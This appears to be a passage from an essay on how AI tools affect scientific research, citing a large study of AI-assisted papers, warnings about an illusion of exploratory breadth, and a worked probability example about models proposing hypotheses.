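Shared assumptions can also limit which questions scientists ask. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.63 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

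The figures do not prove that AI caused these differences. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner and might have published more anyway. The narrowing is also modest, and most of the papers are older than the systems that now prove major theorems. Still, the combination is plausible, because a choice that benefits each scientist can reduce variety overall.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett had warned of such a narrowing in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), and were especially concerned that scientists would not notice it. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. Researchers may also think they understand a subject better than they do because a model predicts it well, or treat a model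 as neutral when it is not. An outside observer could detect the illusion of breadth by counting topics, as Hao and colleagues did, but a scientist looking only at her own growing list of results could not.

However, AI makes it much easier to follow Feyerabend's advice. Scientists often neglect a rival theory because working out its predictions would take years, and programs can now do more of that work. The CMS physicists could run five anomaly searches with different assumptions on the same collisions. OpenAI's model, which worked on about 4,000 mathematical problems, found a multiplication algorithm that most experts had thought impossible and that a person with limited time would have had good reason not to look for.

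Easier testing broadens research only if the system proposes the right hypothesis. Suppose that for half of all problems, a model has a 1 per cent chance of proposing the right explanation at each attempt, and for the other half it has no chance. After 300 independent attempts, it will have found the explanation for about 95 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or about 48 per cent of all problems. Further attempts can raise that total to at most 50 per cent. A second model would help if it could propose explanations that the first cannot. The studies of shared errors give some reason to doubt that it would, but they tested answers to set questions, and models may differ more in the hypotheses they propose.
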